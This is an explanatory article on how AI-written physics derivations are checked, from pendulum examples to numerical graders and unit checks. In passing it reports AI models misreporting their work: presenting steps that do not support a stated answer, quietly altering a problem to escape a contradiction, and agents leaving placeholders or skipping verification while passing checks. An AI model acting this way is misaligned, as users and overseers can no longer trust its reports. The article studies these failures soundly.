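# Checking physics derivations written by AI: methods and their limits

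## What a physics derivation is and where a machine-written one goes wrong

A derivation in physics is a chain of steps from stated assumptions about a physical system to a result, usually a formula or a number. Physicists use derivations to find out what a theory predicts, such as how long a planet takes to circle its star. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write research-level derivations quickly, but checking has not sped up to match. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) points out that an expert may need days to go through an argument that takes minutes to generate. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bottleneck across the sciences, where machines generate hypotheses faster than the few people able to test them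 can keep up.

### What goes into a derivation

A pendulum can show the parts of a derivation. A weight of mass m hangs on a string of length L. Someone pulls it aside to an angle θ₀ and lets go. The problem is to find how long one full swing, there and back, takes.

Before there is anything to calculate, somebody has to choose a model of the system. Real strings stretch, real weights have a size, and both push air about. The textbook replaces all this with a point mass on a weightless string of fixed length, swinging in one plane from a support that stays still, with no air. Then there are conventions, which are agreements about how to write things down. The angle θ counts radians from the vertical. "Period" means the trip there and back. (A clockmaker's "seconds pendulum" takes one second each way, so its period is two seconds. Anyone who counts single swings gets half the number and has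 made no mistake.)

Now the algebra. By the time the weight has swung down from θ₀ to a smaller angle θ, it has lost some height, and conservation of energy turns the lost height into speed:

½ m L² (dθ/dt)² = m g L (cos θ − cos θ₀)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and dθ/dt is the rate at which the angle changes. The mass cancels. The equation gives the speed at every angle, so one can add up the time over a quarter of the swing and multiply by four. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, take this route, and after a change of variable they reach

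T = 4 √(L/g) ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin²φ), with φ running from 0 to π/2 and k = sin(θ₀/2)

This is exact for the idealised pendulum, but no combination of elementary functions equals the integral, so the last ingredient is an approximation. When k is small, the quantity under the integral is close to 1 + ½k² sin²φ. Over a quarter-turn sin²φ averages ½, and k is close to θ₀/2. Putting these together gives

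T = 2π √(L/g) (1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

where the dots stand for smaller terms. Daniel Bernoulli's family name has been on the correction since 1749, and it earns its keep. Without it, Lima and Arun calculate, the formula is off by more than 0.1% once the swing passes 7 degrees; with it, the error stays below that level up to 41 degrees. A result of this kind always carries such a range with it, whether or not the author writes the range down.

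### How a model writes one

A language model writes text one short piece at a time, picking a likely continuation of everything so far. Most current models also write out long working before they answer. This process does not by itself guarantee that a line of algebra follows from the line above it. Training strongly favors valid steps, and the strongest models mostly produce them.

For research problems, people tend to use an agent, a language model connected to software that lets it run code, search and work over many steps. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems for testing agents and sketches how a solution should go. One problem asks for the "Page time" of a certain black string, a quantity in black hole theory. The solver has to find an older paper that treats a similar case in five dimensions and rewrite its equations for four. It then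 has to write a script that solves them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations are hard to handle, and read off the answer. One of the older paper's authors needed about a day. The best agent in the test cost less than three dollars a problem on average.

Longer projects look messier and can produce more output than anyone reads line by line. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes supervising the model Claude through a full calculation in particle theory using only text prompts, which took two weeks, more than 110 drafts and over 40 hours of computing on a local machine. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, says in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) that his agents run more or less around the clock.

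Reading a machine-written derivation quickly does little to reveal its errors. A confused student usually leaves signs, such as a crossing-out or a suspicious jump, but a model's wrong derivations tend to look like its right ones. *Automation and Validation*, a blog post, describes AI results as "plausible by construction". A confident error is a wrong answer given with no sign that it is less certain than a right one.

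### Checks, and the two ways they fail

A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects a derivation or its result. It can be a program, a second model, or a person working by hand. A false acceptance occurs when a check accepts a derivation or result that is wrong, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects one that is correct.

False rejections take up experts' time. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines an audit that used Claude to search published astrophysics papers and reported 872 "major errors". Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, read a few of the entries on papers he knew. The first entry listed as an error a paper's claim that simulations agreed with observations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and he saw no error.

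What we can conclude from a check depends on whether it tests a necessary or a sufficient condition. Every correct result meets a necessary condition, but some wrong results may meet it too. Only correct results meet a sufficient condition. Consistency checks test conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. For example, the money going into a transaction must equal the money coming out, so accounts that don't balance contain a mistake, but accounts can balance and still record a payment to the wrong person. Consistency checks take little work, and if the check itself is sound, a failure is far more informative than a pass.

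### Four places where an error can sit

A derivation can be set up correctly and still go wrong in the algebra, through a lost sign, a dropped factor or a term on the wrong side. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematics underlying particle physics. The top dozen scored above 95%. One of the failures came on a problem about the Higgs particle, where GPT-5.6-Terra chose the right method but wrote 4λ²v² instead of 2λ²v² for the square of the particle's mass, and so got the wrong final answer.

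Signs, factors of 2π and the normalisation of a quantity (the overall factor in its definition) depend on conventions that a problem may not state. In the same test, Kimi-K3 correctly derived the charge that the problem asked for, but then multiplied it by a constant to convert it to a more familiar normalisation, which made its answer wrong. The person who sets the problem can also be at fault. Chandra and colleagues discovered after their final runs that two of their 50 problems left conventions partly open, and they had to accept more than one answer.

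Differing conventions can also make a correct solution fail a check. 新浪网's *当AI做物理题时，它悄悄改了题目* (2026), a Chinese news report on a method for training models in physics, describes a problem about a gas going through a cycle. The model counted work done on the gas as positive, while the automatic checker counted work done by the gas as positive. Both conventions are standard, but they differ by a minus sign, so the solution failed four of nine tests even though all its final answers were right.

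**The choice of model or approximation.** A calculation can be flawless but describe a different system from the one in the problem. The leading example in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the method in that news report, shows this error. A spring releases a ball, which slides along a horizontal rail from A to B and then down a quarter-circle of radius R into an electric field. A language model wrote that A and B differ in height by R, though the problem says the rail is horizontal. A few lines later it arrived at v² = −gR, which is impossible for a real speed. Without rechecking the geometry, it set the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction and continued with what was now a different problem.

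A derivation can go wrong at this stage in several ways. *PhysElite* (2026), a test built on olympiad problems, distinguishes misreading the set-up from choosing a law that does not apply to it. *CMPhysBench* (2025), which covers the physics of solids and other condensed matter, has a separate category for inappropriate idealisations.

**The match with nature.** A derivation can follow correctly from a sensible model and still fail to predict what a real object does. Stopwatch measurements of pendulums depart from the exact curve at amplitudes above about 35 degrees, which Lima and Arun attribute to air. They hung a 0.4 kg lead cylinder on 1.5 m of sewing thread, timed it with a laser, and got much closer to the airless prediction. Rereading the algebra would not have revealed the discrepancy. A benchmark of solved problems would miss it too, because its reference answer (the answer counted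 as correct) usually comes from the same idealised model.

These kinds of error overlap. When counting the lines in a diagram of particle interactions, GPT-5.6-Luna did not account for an internal line having two ends. Liu and colleagues classify this as wrong physics, but someone else could fairly call it bookkeeping. *PhysMaster* (2025) uses a coarser split between "using the wrong physics" and getting the execution wrong.

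The split between calculation and conceptual errors still matters because they need different remedies. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models 43 problems, each of which changed a condition in a published theory and required the model to work out what follows. The models worked once from memory and once with tools for search and symbolic computation. Across 209 pairs of answers, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with the tools, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The two runs also differed in how much reasoning the models could do, so the tools may not explain the whole drop in calculation errors, but they clearly did little to reduce conceptual ones.

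Some elementary errors have become rare. For *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and found almost no errors in units or dimensions. *CMPhysBench* reports that unit errors make up under 2% of the total.

### Three wrong pendulums

Suppose a model returns the pendulum derivation with one of these errors in it, in the same even tone as the correct version.

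- (a) The period comes out as 2π√(g/L)(1 + θ₀²/16). For small swings the angular frequency is √(g/L), and the period is 2π divided by it. The model multiplied.
- (b) The period comes out as 2π√(L/g)(1 + θ₀²/8). The model forgot that sin²φ averages ½, so the correction is twice as large as it should be. For a swing of 20 degrees, it lengthens the period by 1.5% where the right figure is 0.8%.
- (c) The problem concerns a uniform rod of length L swinging from one end, and the model treats it as a point mass on a string. The answer, 2π√(L/g)(1 + θ₀²/16), is right for the string. The rod's mass lies spread along its length, and its true period for small swings is 2π√(2L/3g), about 18% shorter.

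Errors (a) and (b) sit in the algebra. Error (c) sits in the choice of model, and every line after that choice is correct.

### The answer and the steps

Most tests of AI physics check only the final answer of a derivation, which a grader (a program, model or person) compares with a reference answer. Because one formula can be written in many equivalent forms, Chandra and colleagues had agents convert their formulas into numbers to make the comparison easier. This method is fast, but it requires an answer that is already known, so it can't be used for new research.

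A correct answer also gives little information about how the model reached it. Liu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the central charge of a certain field theory, which depends on a parameter λ. The last line of the displayed working simplifies to 2 for every λ. The model then cited "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and stated the correct formula, which does depend on λ. The displayed steps do not produce this formula, so the model may have remembered it. Averaged over the 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers rested on reasoning that did not support them. The rate was close to zero for the strongest models and roughly 20 to 40% for the Llama family.

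This matters a good deal to someone who wants to reuse the method on a case with no known answer, though it may not matter to someone who only needs the formula. It also matters in training. Cornelio and colleagues note that a common training method rewards a model for a verified final response without examining the steps in between. Yang and colleagues add that such a reward can go to a correct answer built on wrong premises, so training repeats the false acceptance at scale. Some tests therefore grade the argument too. In Zhang and colleagues' set of published results to rederive, GPT-5.6 Sol got 31 parts wrong, and 20 of those answers were incomplete or unsupported. Some stated a result without the derivation the problem asked for.

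### Five views on how to check

People who work on this problem favor different remedies. Some want to obtain the result again by an independent route, often numerically, and compare the two. Others would test the result against units, limiting cases and conservation laws, which any correct answer must respect. Advocates of formal proof want the argument written for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Some give the derivation to other language models to review, since these models can read as fast as the first model writes. Others think an expert must make the final check, because someone has to judge whether the derivation describes the system that the question was about.

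## The view that independent computation should confirm the result

Advocates of independent computation want a second calculation of the same quantity, by a route that shares as few steps as possible with the first. Because each calculation could go wrong in many ways, two unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same number. Physicists checked results this way long before language models. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a recent case in which GPT-5 Pro derived a formula for the gravitational waves from a class of cosmic strings, hypothetical thread-like relics of the early universe. The formula agreed with simulations a physicist had already run.

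Independent computation is attractive largely because it is practical. A laptop with general-purpose software can evaluate most formulas at a thousand points in less than a second, and nobody has to build a library of formally stated physics first. Deng, Wang and colleagues consider formal languages highly impractical for complex numerical simulations today (*Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, 2026). Numerical checks also help catch wrong factors. A tired reader can overlook a missing 2, but a formula that is off by a factor of 2 gives a wrong value wherever the quantity isn't zero.

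### Deciding whether two formulas are equal

When two derivations end in formulas that look different, a computer algebra system (a program that manipulates symbols by the rules of algebra and calculus) can often show whether the formulas are equal. SymPy is a free one that runs in the programming language Python. The user declares the variables (say, that L and g are positive real numbers), subtracts one formula from the other and has the program simplify the difference. If the result is zero, the formulas are equal wherever the declarations hold. If it isn't zero, the formulas may differ, or the program may have missed an identity.

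Evaluating both formulas at random points tests whether they agree without simplifying either one. For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives an exact bound on how often this test can miss a difference. Suppose the difference between two polynomials, in any number of variables, is a nonzero polynomial of degree d, and a value for each variable is chosen at random from a finite set S. The difference then evaluates to zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in S. With one variable, this is because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For d = 20 and a million values, the probability is at most one in 50,000. A second independent draw lowers the bound to one in 2.5 billion.

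The lemma assumes exact arithmetic. It covers polynomials and, after one clears the denominators, ratios of polynomials, but physics formulas also contain functions such as sines and exponentials. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so someone who tested only whole numbers between one and a million would wrongly conclude that it was zero everywhere. Drawing from a continuous range fixes this example, but no method works for every formula. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson considered expressions built from rational numbers, π, ln 2, a variable, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions, combined by adding, subtracting, multiplying and nesting. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero everywhere. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, these expressions can encode questions about whole-number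 solutions of equations, and no algorithm can answer all such questions.

Richardson's theorem rules out a method that always works, but methods that usually work can easily handle many of the formulas in physics papers. The theorem does mean that a failure to simplify the difference between two formulas to zero is weak evidence of a mistake. A single point where the formulas differ by more than rounding error is conclusive. It makes sense to run both tests, because simplifying can prove that the formulas are equal and trying random points can find a counterexample.

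Either test can mislead if it covers the wrong range of values. √(x²) equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, so a test at positive points would pass a formula that has the wrong sign at negative ones. The problem is worse for complex numbers, because their square roots and logarithms have more than one possible value and software has to choose one. The chosen value jumps across a line in the complex plane called a branch cut. With the usual choice, the rule ln(ab) = ln a + ln b fails for a = b = −1, because the left side is 0 and the right side is 2πi. A derivation that crosses a branch cut without accounting for the jump can agree with a numerical test on one side of the cut and disagree on the other.

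The software needs checking too. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (2022) describes a program that translates formulas from a standard reference library, kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, into the commercial computer algebra systems Maple and Mathematica. The comparison tests the library and the systems against each other.

### Solving the original equations again

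Two formulas that come from the same chain of steps may share a mistake. A more independent route is to go back to the equations of motion and solve them numerically. For the pendulum, Newton's second law gives

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

A program starts the weight at angle θ₀ with zero speed and calculates its motion in tiny time steps. When the weight reaches the vertical, the program multiplies the elapsed time by four to get the period. It uses neither the integral nor the series from the derivation. For a release at 1 radian (about 57 degrees), the program calculates a period of 1.0663 times T₀, where T₀ = 2π√(L/g) is the period for small swings.

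The correct second-order formula, 1 + θ₀²/16, gives 1.0625. Error (b), which has 8 in place of 16, gives 1.125 and is clearly wrong. The correct formula doesn't match the simulation exactly either, because it leaves out smaller terms, so requiring six matching digits would rule it out.

Halving the angle helps tell a legitimate gap from a mistake. The largest term the correct formula omits grows as the fourth power of θ₀, so the gap should shrink roughly sixteenfold. It falls from 0.0038 at 1 radian to 0.00023 at half a radian, which is close to that. For error (b), the gap falls only from 0.059 to 0.015, about a factor of four, which points to a mistake in the θ₀² term.

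Error (a), the upside-down fraction, is even easier to catch. For a string one metre long, it gives 20.9 seconds for a swing that takes 2.1. But theorists often choose units in which constants such as g and L equal 1. In those units √(g/L) and √(L/g) are equal, so the computation doesn't reveal the error.

The whole procedure can fail to detect error (c), which treats the rod as a weight on a string. If the model that wrote the derivation also writes the program, it will probably reuse the derivation's equation, given above. The simulation then agrees with the formula, up to the expected gap, but both are wrong for the rod, whose equation has 3g/2L in place of g/L. A one-metre rod released at 1 radian takes 1.75 seconds to swing there and back, but the program gives 2.14. Even a program with the right equation would not reveal the error if it output only the ratio of the period to the small-swing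 period, because that ratio is 1.0663 for both the rod and the weight on a string.

### Grading a function against test cases

People who train models need to run such comparisons many thousands of times without supervision. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, built a grader for this purpose. Each problem comes with an empty Python function that has named inputs, such as the number of spacetime dimensions, and a description of what it should return. The model derives the result and writes the final formula into the function. The grader runs this function and a reference function on the same inputs, usually five sets, and accepts the answer if the two outputs agree to within 10⁻⁶ on every set. The model can write its formula in any equivalent form, which removes one common reason graders reject correct answers.

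To pass, a wrong formula would have to match the reference at all of those inputs, which Woodward and colleagues consider highly improbable. They also looked for correct answers marked wrong, and found that the grader or the reference code failed in 91 of 140,058 graded attempts, or 0.065%. That figure excludes correct physics in faulty code, because a solution that crashes or runs for more than ten seconds counts as wrong. Having GPT-5 work through 3,699 candidate problems to confirm their answers cost roughly $1,000, or 27 cents per problem.

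The tolerance is a fixed amount rather than a percentage, and Woodward and colleagues override it in fewer than one task in a thousand. A fixed tolerance works for numbers of ordinary size, but if the correct answer is 10⁻⁹, a function that always returns zero will pass. If the correct answer is 10¹², two correct functions may fail to match, because the standard number format on a computer carries about 16 digits and can't represent differences as small as 10⁻⁶.

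Woodward and colleagues had other difficulties building the data. Test inputs drawn at random often fell outside the physically allowed range, so they had a language model choose the inputs. Every problem also needed a note specifying its conventions, and some of these notes gave away part of the method. After they corrected these notes, the score of a model they had trained fell from about 60 to 54. In one case the reference code handled only some of the test inputs, and the grader rejected better programs because they handled all of them.

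The format also limits the questions one can ask. Woodward and colleagues point out that many tasks in theoretical physics end in a proof or a derivation. To use one, they have to turn it into a question with a checkable answer, such as a missing coefficient, the ratio of two quantities, a label from a short list or a yes-or-no verdict. A model has an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no verdict correctly without doing any of the physics, although they report that they haven't seen models do this.

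### Checking the steps

In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to score solutions without a reference answer by checking their steps. Their agent splits a written solution into numbered steps. For each calculation, it writes a short SymPy script, runs it and compares the output with the line in the solution. It then accepts or rejects the whole solution. The agent repeats this ten times, and the solution's score is the average verdict. Gao and colleagues tested the method on problems from TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. A typical solution had about eight steps, and the agent wrote scripts for 83% of them.

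One of their examples is an error that this method ought to catch. The problem concerns how clumps of dark matter trace the overall density of matter, and solving it requires the integral of X times a bell curve of width σ, over all X above a cutoff ν. The solution gave σ²/√(2π) · exp(−ν²/2σ²), but SymPy got σ/√(2π) · exp(−ν²/2σ²), which has one fewer factor of σ. The agent found similar slips in a second integral and rejected the solution. It also confirmed that several later steps followed correctly from the wrong integrals, so whoever repairs the solution knows to start with the integrals.

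The scripts did not test an earlier line of the same solution, which rewrites 1 + bX > 0 as X > −1/b. That step is valid only if b is positive, and the problem does not specify the sign of b.

The scores from this experiment are out of date because they come from 2025 models. On the 11 hardest problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 29.3% right in a single attempt. Choosing from 50 attempts at each problem, the SymPy agent picked a correct solution for six of the 11, compared with four for a majority vote and three for the same model judging without SymPy. On 14 somewhat easier problems, the majority vote got 11 right and the SymPy agent got 10. Gaps of one or two problems are too small to rank these methods. Gao and colleagues note that some of the gain came from having a model recheck each step, whether or not it ran any code.

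A script can also look more rigorous than it is. On a problem about particles created in an expanding universe, the agent rejected a solution because a formula lacked a factor aₑ in the denominator. The script behind this verdict started from a value the agent had typed in for the integral in question, rather than computing it, and then took the imaginary part, which anyone can do by hand. The script as printed leads to −√(k² − aₑ²m²)/H, the same as the solution's result, and the extra aₑ appears only in the output recorded beneath the script. For another step, the agent put its reasoning in comments, which Python ignores. The solution was far from the expert's and deserved to fail, but the computation did not establish that. Gao and colleagues themselves call this case less convincing than the first.

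SymPy also lacks general tools for some of the mathematics that theorists use most, including the tensors of general relativity and the path integrals of quantum field theory. The agent sometimes marked down correct steps because it could not verify them, so advanced derivations were more likely to be wrongly rejected.

### Numerical feedback during a derivation

A numerical check can steer a derivation as well as judge it at the end. Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, used one to find a formula for the radiation from a loop of cosmic string. The power at the Nth harmonic (N times the basic frequency) depends on an integral over all directions in space. The integrand is a product of two factors of the form

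f(t) = [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²)

where t is the cosine of the angle between the direction and one of two fixed lines. A computer can work out this integral for any particular N and any angle between the lines. Earlier attempts had found a formula only for special cases.

The language model, Gemini Deep Think, proposed intermediate expressions, each with a Python function to evaluate it. A program compared the function's output with a high-precision numerical integral at random parameter values and sent the size of the mismatch, or the error message, back to the model. The program discarded more than 80% of about 600 candidates, and the search produced six different methods of solution.

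Brenner and colleagues then wanted a simple formula for large N. The first version did not fit the numbers well enough, so they had the model work out the next term, which made the fit excellent. The numerical comparison is especially valuable here because the derivation is not rigorous. It replaces every coefficient in an infinite series with its large-N form, including coefficients so far along the series that this form no longer holds. The finished formula still gets closer to the exact series as N increases from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

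The same project shows how rounding errors can make a correct method fail. Three of the six methods expand f(t) in powers of t. They are mathematically correct, but the expansion contains enormous terms of alternating sign that must cancel to leave a result of ordinary size. At N = 20 the largest terms are around 10²⁶, so calculating with 16 digits produces rounding errors of around 10¹⁰. All six methods agreed with the numerical integral for N below about 15, but one of the three that use the expansion failed completely at N = 20. Carrying more digits fixes this, and one program that Gemini wrote for the problem uses at least 60. Brenner and colleagues count both algebraic errors and numerical breakdowns in their 80%, so some of the discarded candidates may have been mathematically correct but implemented in code that was vulnerable to rounding errors.

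The points t = 1 and t = −1 need similar care because the fraction f(t) becomes 0/0 there. Its limit at each point is finite, but a program that evaluates the fraction exactly there gets no usable number. Close to these points, the subtraction in the numerator loses precision. These problems affect the numerical integral as well as the candidates. If the integral is wrong, the search will tend to select formulas that are wrong in the same way.

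The scoring missed one error, in the fifth method, where the written formula lacked a factor of 4j + 1 in a denominator (j numbers the terms of the series). A researcher found it only later, by having a larger version of the model check the derivations. Brenner and colleagues do not explain why the scoring missed it. The program scored only the code, which may have been right even though the formula in the text was wrong.

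The cosmic-string problem also suited the method unusually well because anyone can compute the target number without knowing the formula. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), which describes the search system, acknowledges that inventing a suitable score for open-ended research takes considerable expertise and creativity.

### Programs that run but describe the wrong system

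For many research problems, the derivation is partly a program, and a program that runs without errors can still be wrong. Deng and colleagues had models reproduce figures from published papers on systems of many interacting quantum particles. For one figure, about electrons that hop between sites on two parallel chains, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote two scripts under different set-ups. Both eventually ran, but one had the wrong number of electrons, and the other had an error in the hopping terms that made the energy operator non-Hermitian, which means the operator did not describe a physical system of this kind.

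Their remedy is a pair of verifiers. The first checks the programming by testing each function in the script separately, then testing longer and longer sequences of them together. If a script has ten functions and each is right with probability 0.95, the whole script is right only about 60% of the time, so it helps to find all the faults at once. The second verifier checks the physics. It compares the script with a checklist of what the system and settings should be, runs variants of the problem whose answers are already known, and increases the numerical effort until the result stops changing. In one task, about electrons in a bowl-shaped trap, the checklist exposed a wrong value for the depth of the trap. After the repairs, the verifier doubled the number of passes in the calculation from 40 to 80 to check that the answer had settled.

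Deng and colleagues tested the programming verifier on all 100 of their tasks, and in most combinations of model and topic every script eventually ran. With limited resources, they tested the physics verifier on only five tasks. It clearly beat the simpler set-ups there, but people had written its checklists and known answers by hand for each task. Much of its ability to catch wrong physics therefore came from physicists who already knew the correct physics.

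Programs can also pass a simple check without doing the required work. *More with Less* (2026) reports on agents that translate scientific code from one programming framework to another. The basic check was to compile and run each program and inspect its output. Of 999 programs, 117 passed this check but failed a stricter review. In 31 of these, the agent had left a placeholder instead of a real implementation, and in 25 it had skipped the verification. A language model did the stricter review, so these counts are estimates.

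### When there is no second route, or both routes share a mistake

Some results would take too much computation to check independently. To describe n quantum particles with two states each, a computer generally has to store 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵, and each further particle doubles it. Physicists develop approximations for large systems because they can't do the exact calculation. They can compare the two only for small systems, and have to trust that nothing new happens in large ones. A claim that something holds for every possible system is also hard to test by computation. A computer can try many examples and may find a counterexample, but it can't try them all.

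More often, a second route exists but isn't independent. A model that has misread a problem tends to write code that solves the misread version. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, tools did little to reduce conceptual errors. Checking with a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Woodward and colleagues had Gemini write their synthetic problems, with reference solutions and code, and kept a problem only if GPT-5 also reached the reference answer. They assume that the two models seldom make the same mistake. This is plausible for a dropped factor of 2, which can happen in any line, but less so for an ambiguous sentence or a standard textbook simplification, which may mislead both models in the same way.

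The best protection is to separate the two routes earlier, by having someone who hasn't seen the derivation, or an agent without access to it, write the program from the original problem. It also helps if the program starts from simpler ingredients than the derivation did. For the swinging rod, it could place a hundred small masses along a rigid line, add up their energies and simulate the line's fall. This program uses no pendulum formula, so it can't contain the wrong one from error (c). But whoever writes it still has to notice that the problem is about a rod.

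## The view that a result should be tested against units, limits and conservation laws

Redoing a calculation can take as long as the original, but a physicist can often reject a wrong result in under a minute because it has the wrong units, gives an absurd answer in a simple case or violates conservation of energy. People who favor consistency checks want software to run these tests on every derivation a model writes. The tests need no reference answer, so they also work on new research. Yang and colleagues point out that checking whether a derivation breaks a conservation law is often much easier than producing the derivation.

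In *DualityCert*, Yu (2026) argues that physics needs its own verifiers. In mathematics a proof settles a statement, so a model can search for a proof that Lean accepts. But many central results in quantum field theory and string theory do not follow from any fixed list of axioms, and experiments are mostly out of reach. Physicists in these fields come to believe a proposal because it keeps passing consistency checks. Yu concludes that a verifier should run those checks rather than imitate a proof assistant.

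Others think a proof assistant can still help here. In *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026), Michael Douglas used Lean on a famous result of this kind, the Seiberg–Witten solution. Douglas stated the unproved physics as explicit postulates and had Lean check what follows from them. Readers of that work have to trust a short list of postulates, while readers of Yu's have to trust that the tests would have exposed a false claim.

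### Units as arithmetic on exponents

Dimensional analysis is the easiest of these checks to automate. A program can store the dimension of a quantity as a list of exponents for mass, length and time. A mass is (1, 0, 0) and a length is (0, 1, 0). An acceleration, which is a length divided by a time squared, is (0, 1, −2), and a plain number is (0, 0, 0). The program then needs three rules:

- Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, dividing subtracts them, and taking a power multiplies the list by that power.
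- Quantities on either side of a plus, minus or equals sign must have identical lists.
- The argument of a function such as exp, log or sin must be a plain number. The series for eˣ begins 1 + x + x²/2, so if x were a length, it would add a number to a length and an area.

In the pendulum's energy equation, the left side is ½ m L² (dθ/dt)². An angle is dimensionless, so dθ/dt has exponents (0, 0, −1) for mass, length and time, and the whole side has exponents (1, 2, −2). The right side, m g L (cos θ − cos θ₀), also has exponents (1, 2, −2), so the equation passes the units check.

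Multiplication can never fail a units check, because it produces a new combination of units. Manzhos and Sokolova, in *Formal Verification of Aerospace Cyber-Physical System Software*, describe additions, comparisons and assignments as the checkpoints. A derivation with many sums is therefore tested thoroughly, while a formula that is a single product is checked only at its equals sign.

Different quantities can also have the same exponents of mass, length and time. Torque and energy are both (1, 2, −2). In radiation medicine, the gray measures the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, and the sievert weights that energy by the harm it does. Both are (0, 2, −2). *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a test of medical physics calculations, needs a separate rule in its grader to distinguish them.

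### What the units leave open

A theorem that Edgar Buckingham published in 1914 shows how much a unit check can settle. Suppose a result depends on n quantities. The units of each can be written as a list of exponents of the base units, such as mass, length and time, and r is the largest number of these lists that are linearly independent. If some product of powers of the n quantities has the same units as the result, the formula must be that product times a function of n − r dimensionless combinations, and the units do not restrict that function.

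Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, works through the pendulum. The period might depend on the mass m, the length L, the acceleration g and the starting angle θ₀, so n is 4. The lists for m, L and g are independent and the angle is a plain number, so r is 3. That leaves one dimensionless combination, θ₀ itself. To find the product of powers, write T = mᵃ Lᵇ gᶜ and match exponents. Mass gives a = 0, length gives b + c = 0, and time gives −2c = 1. The result is

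T = √(L/g) · f(θ₀)

Without any mechanics, the units show that a pendulum's period doesn't depend on its mass and that making the string four times as long doubles the period. But they don't determine f. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula for the period of small swings would pass a units check with any number in place of 2π.

The check catches only one of the three pendulum errors. Error (a) turns the fraction upside down, so its list is (0, 0, −1) instead of the (0, 0, 1) required for a time. Error (b) passes because its f = 2π(1 + θ₀²/8) is dimensionless, like the correct function. Error (c) also passes, although it uses the string's f for the rod, and the rod's correct f is √(2/3) times that value. The check would also pass f = −40, which makes the period negative.

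### Setting ħ and c to 1

Particle physicists usually choose units in which the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ both equal 1. This keeps formulas short but removes most of the unit check. With c = 1, length and time have the same units. With ħ = 1 as well, mass has units of inverse length. A quantity that had three exponents (p, q, s), for mass, length and time, now has only one, p − q − s.

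When the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are set to 1, mass, momentum and energy all have the same dimension, so a formula that adds a momentum to an energy passes the units check. Speeds are dimensionless, so a formula with a stray factor of v also passes. Buckingham's r, the number of independent dimensions, is then at most 1 instead of up to 3, which leaves more dimensionless combinations for the unknown function. Physicists who work on quantum gravity often set Newton's gravitational constant to 1 as well, which reduces r to 0 and lets every formula pass.

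Setting ħ = c = 1 weakens the units test, and restoring the constants at the end does not recover what was lost. With this convention, a quantity's dimensions reduce to a single number, its power of energy. If a one-term formula has the right power, exactly one choice of powers of ħ and c will balance its units, whether or not the formula is correct. To keep the full test, a derivation has to carry both constants from the first line.

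In any system of units, a units check would miss the Higgs error described earlier, where the model gave the particle's squared mass as 4λ²v² instead of 2λ²v², because only the numerical factor is wrong. In units with ħ = c = 1, λ is also dimensionless, so the check would also miss an answer that had λ³ instead of λ² or left λ out.

### Units in programming languages and proof assistants

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software reported the thrusters' impulse in pound-seconds where the specification called for newton-seconds. Those two units have the same dimension, so comparing the exponents of mass, length and time would not have revealed the mix-up. To catch such an error, a checker has to track the units themselves. Such mistakes are still common in code that people write. Allen cites a survey that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems.

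Some programming languages make units part of a variable's type, the label for the kind of value it holds. Before the program runs, the compiler rejects any attempt to add metres to seconds. Andrew Kennedy worked out much of the theory in the 1990s and later brought it to the language F#. He proved that a program that passes the check can't depend on how long a metre is, and derived Buckingham's theorem from that fact.

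Allen's paper concerns a gap in this approach, the conversion between units. An F# programmer who converts metres to feet types in the factor 3.28084. The compiler checks that the factor is labelled "feet per metre" but cannot check the number itself. Allen designed a small language with a built-in conversion operation that takes its factors from declarations and checks them against each other. If someone declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and a yard is 0.9 metres, the checker rejects the set, because 3 × 0.3048 is 0.9144.

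Allen proved the language's properties in Lean, in about 11,100 lines of definitions and proofs, with the model Claude Fable 5 doing much of the work. The properties include a version of Buckingham's theorem for programs. One consequence is that a program that takes only a mass and returns a period must return zero unless it names a particular unit, because no power of a kilogram is a unit of time.

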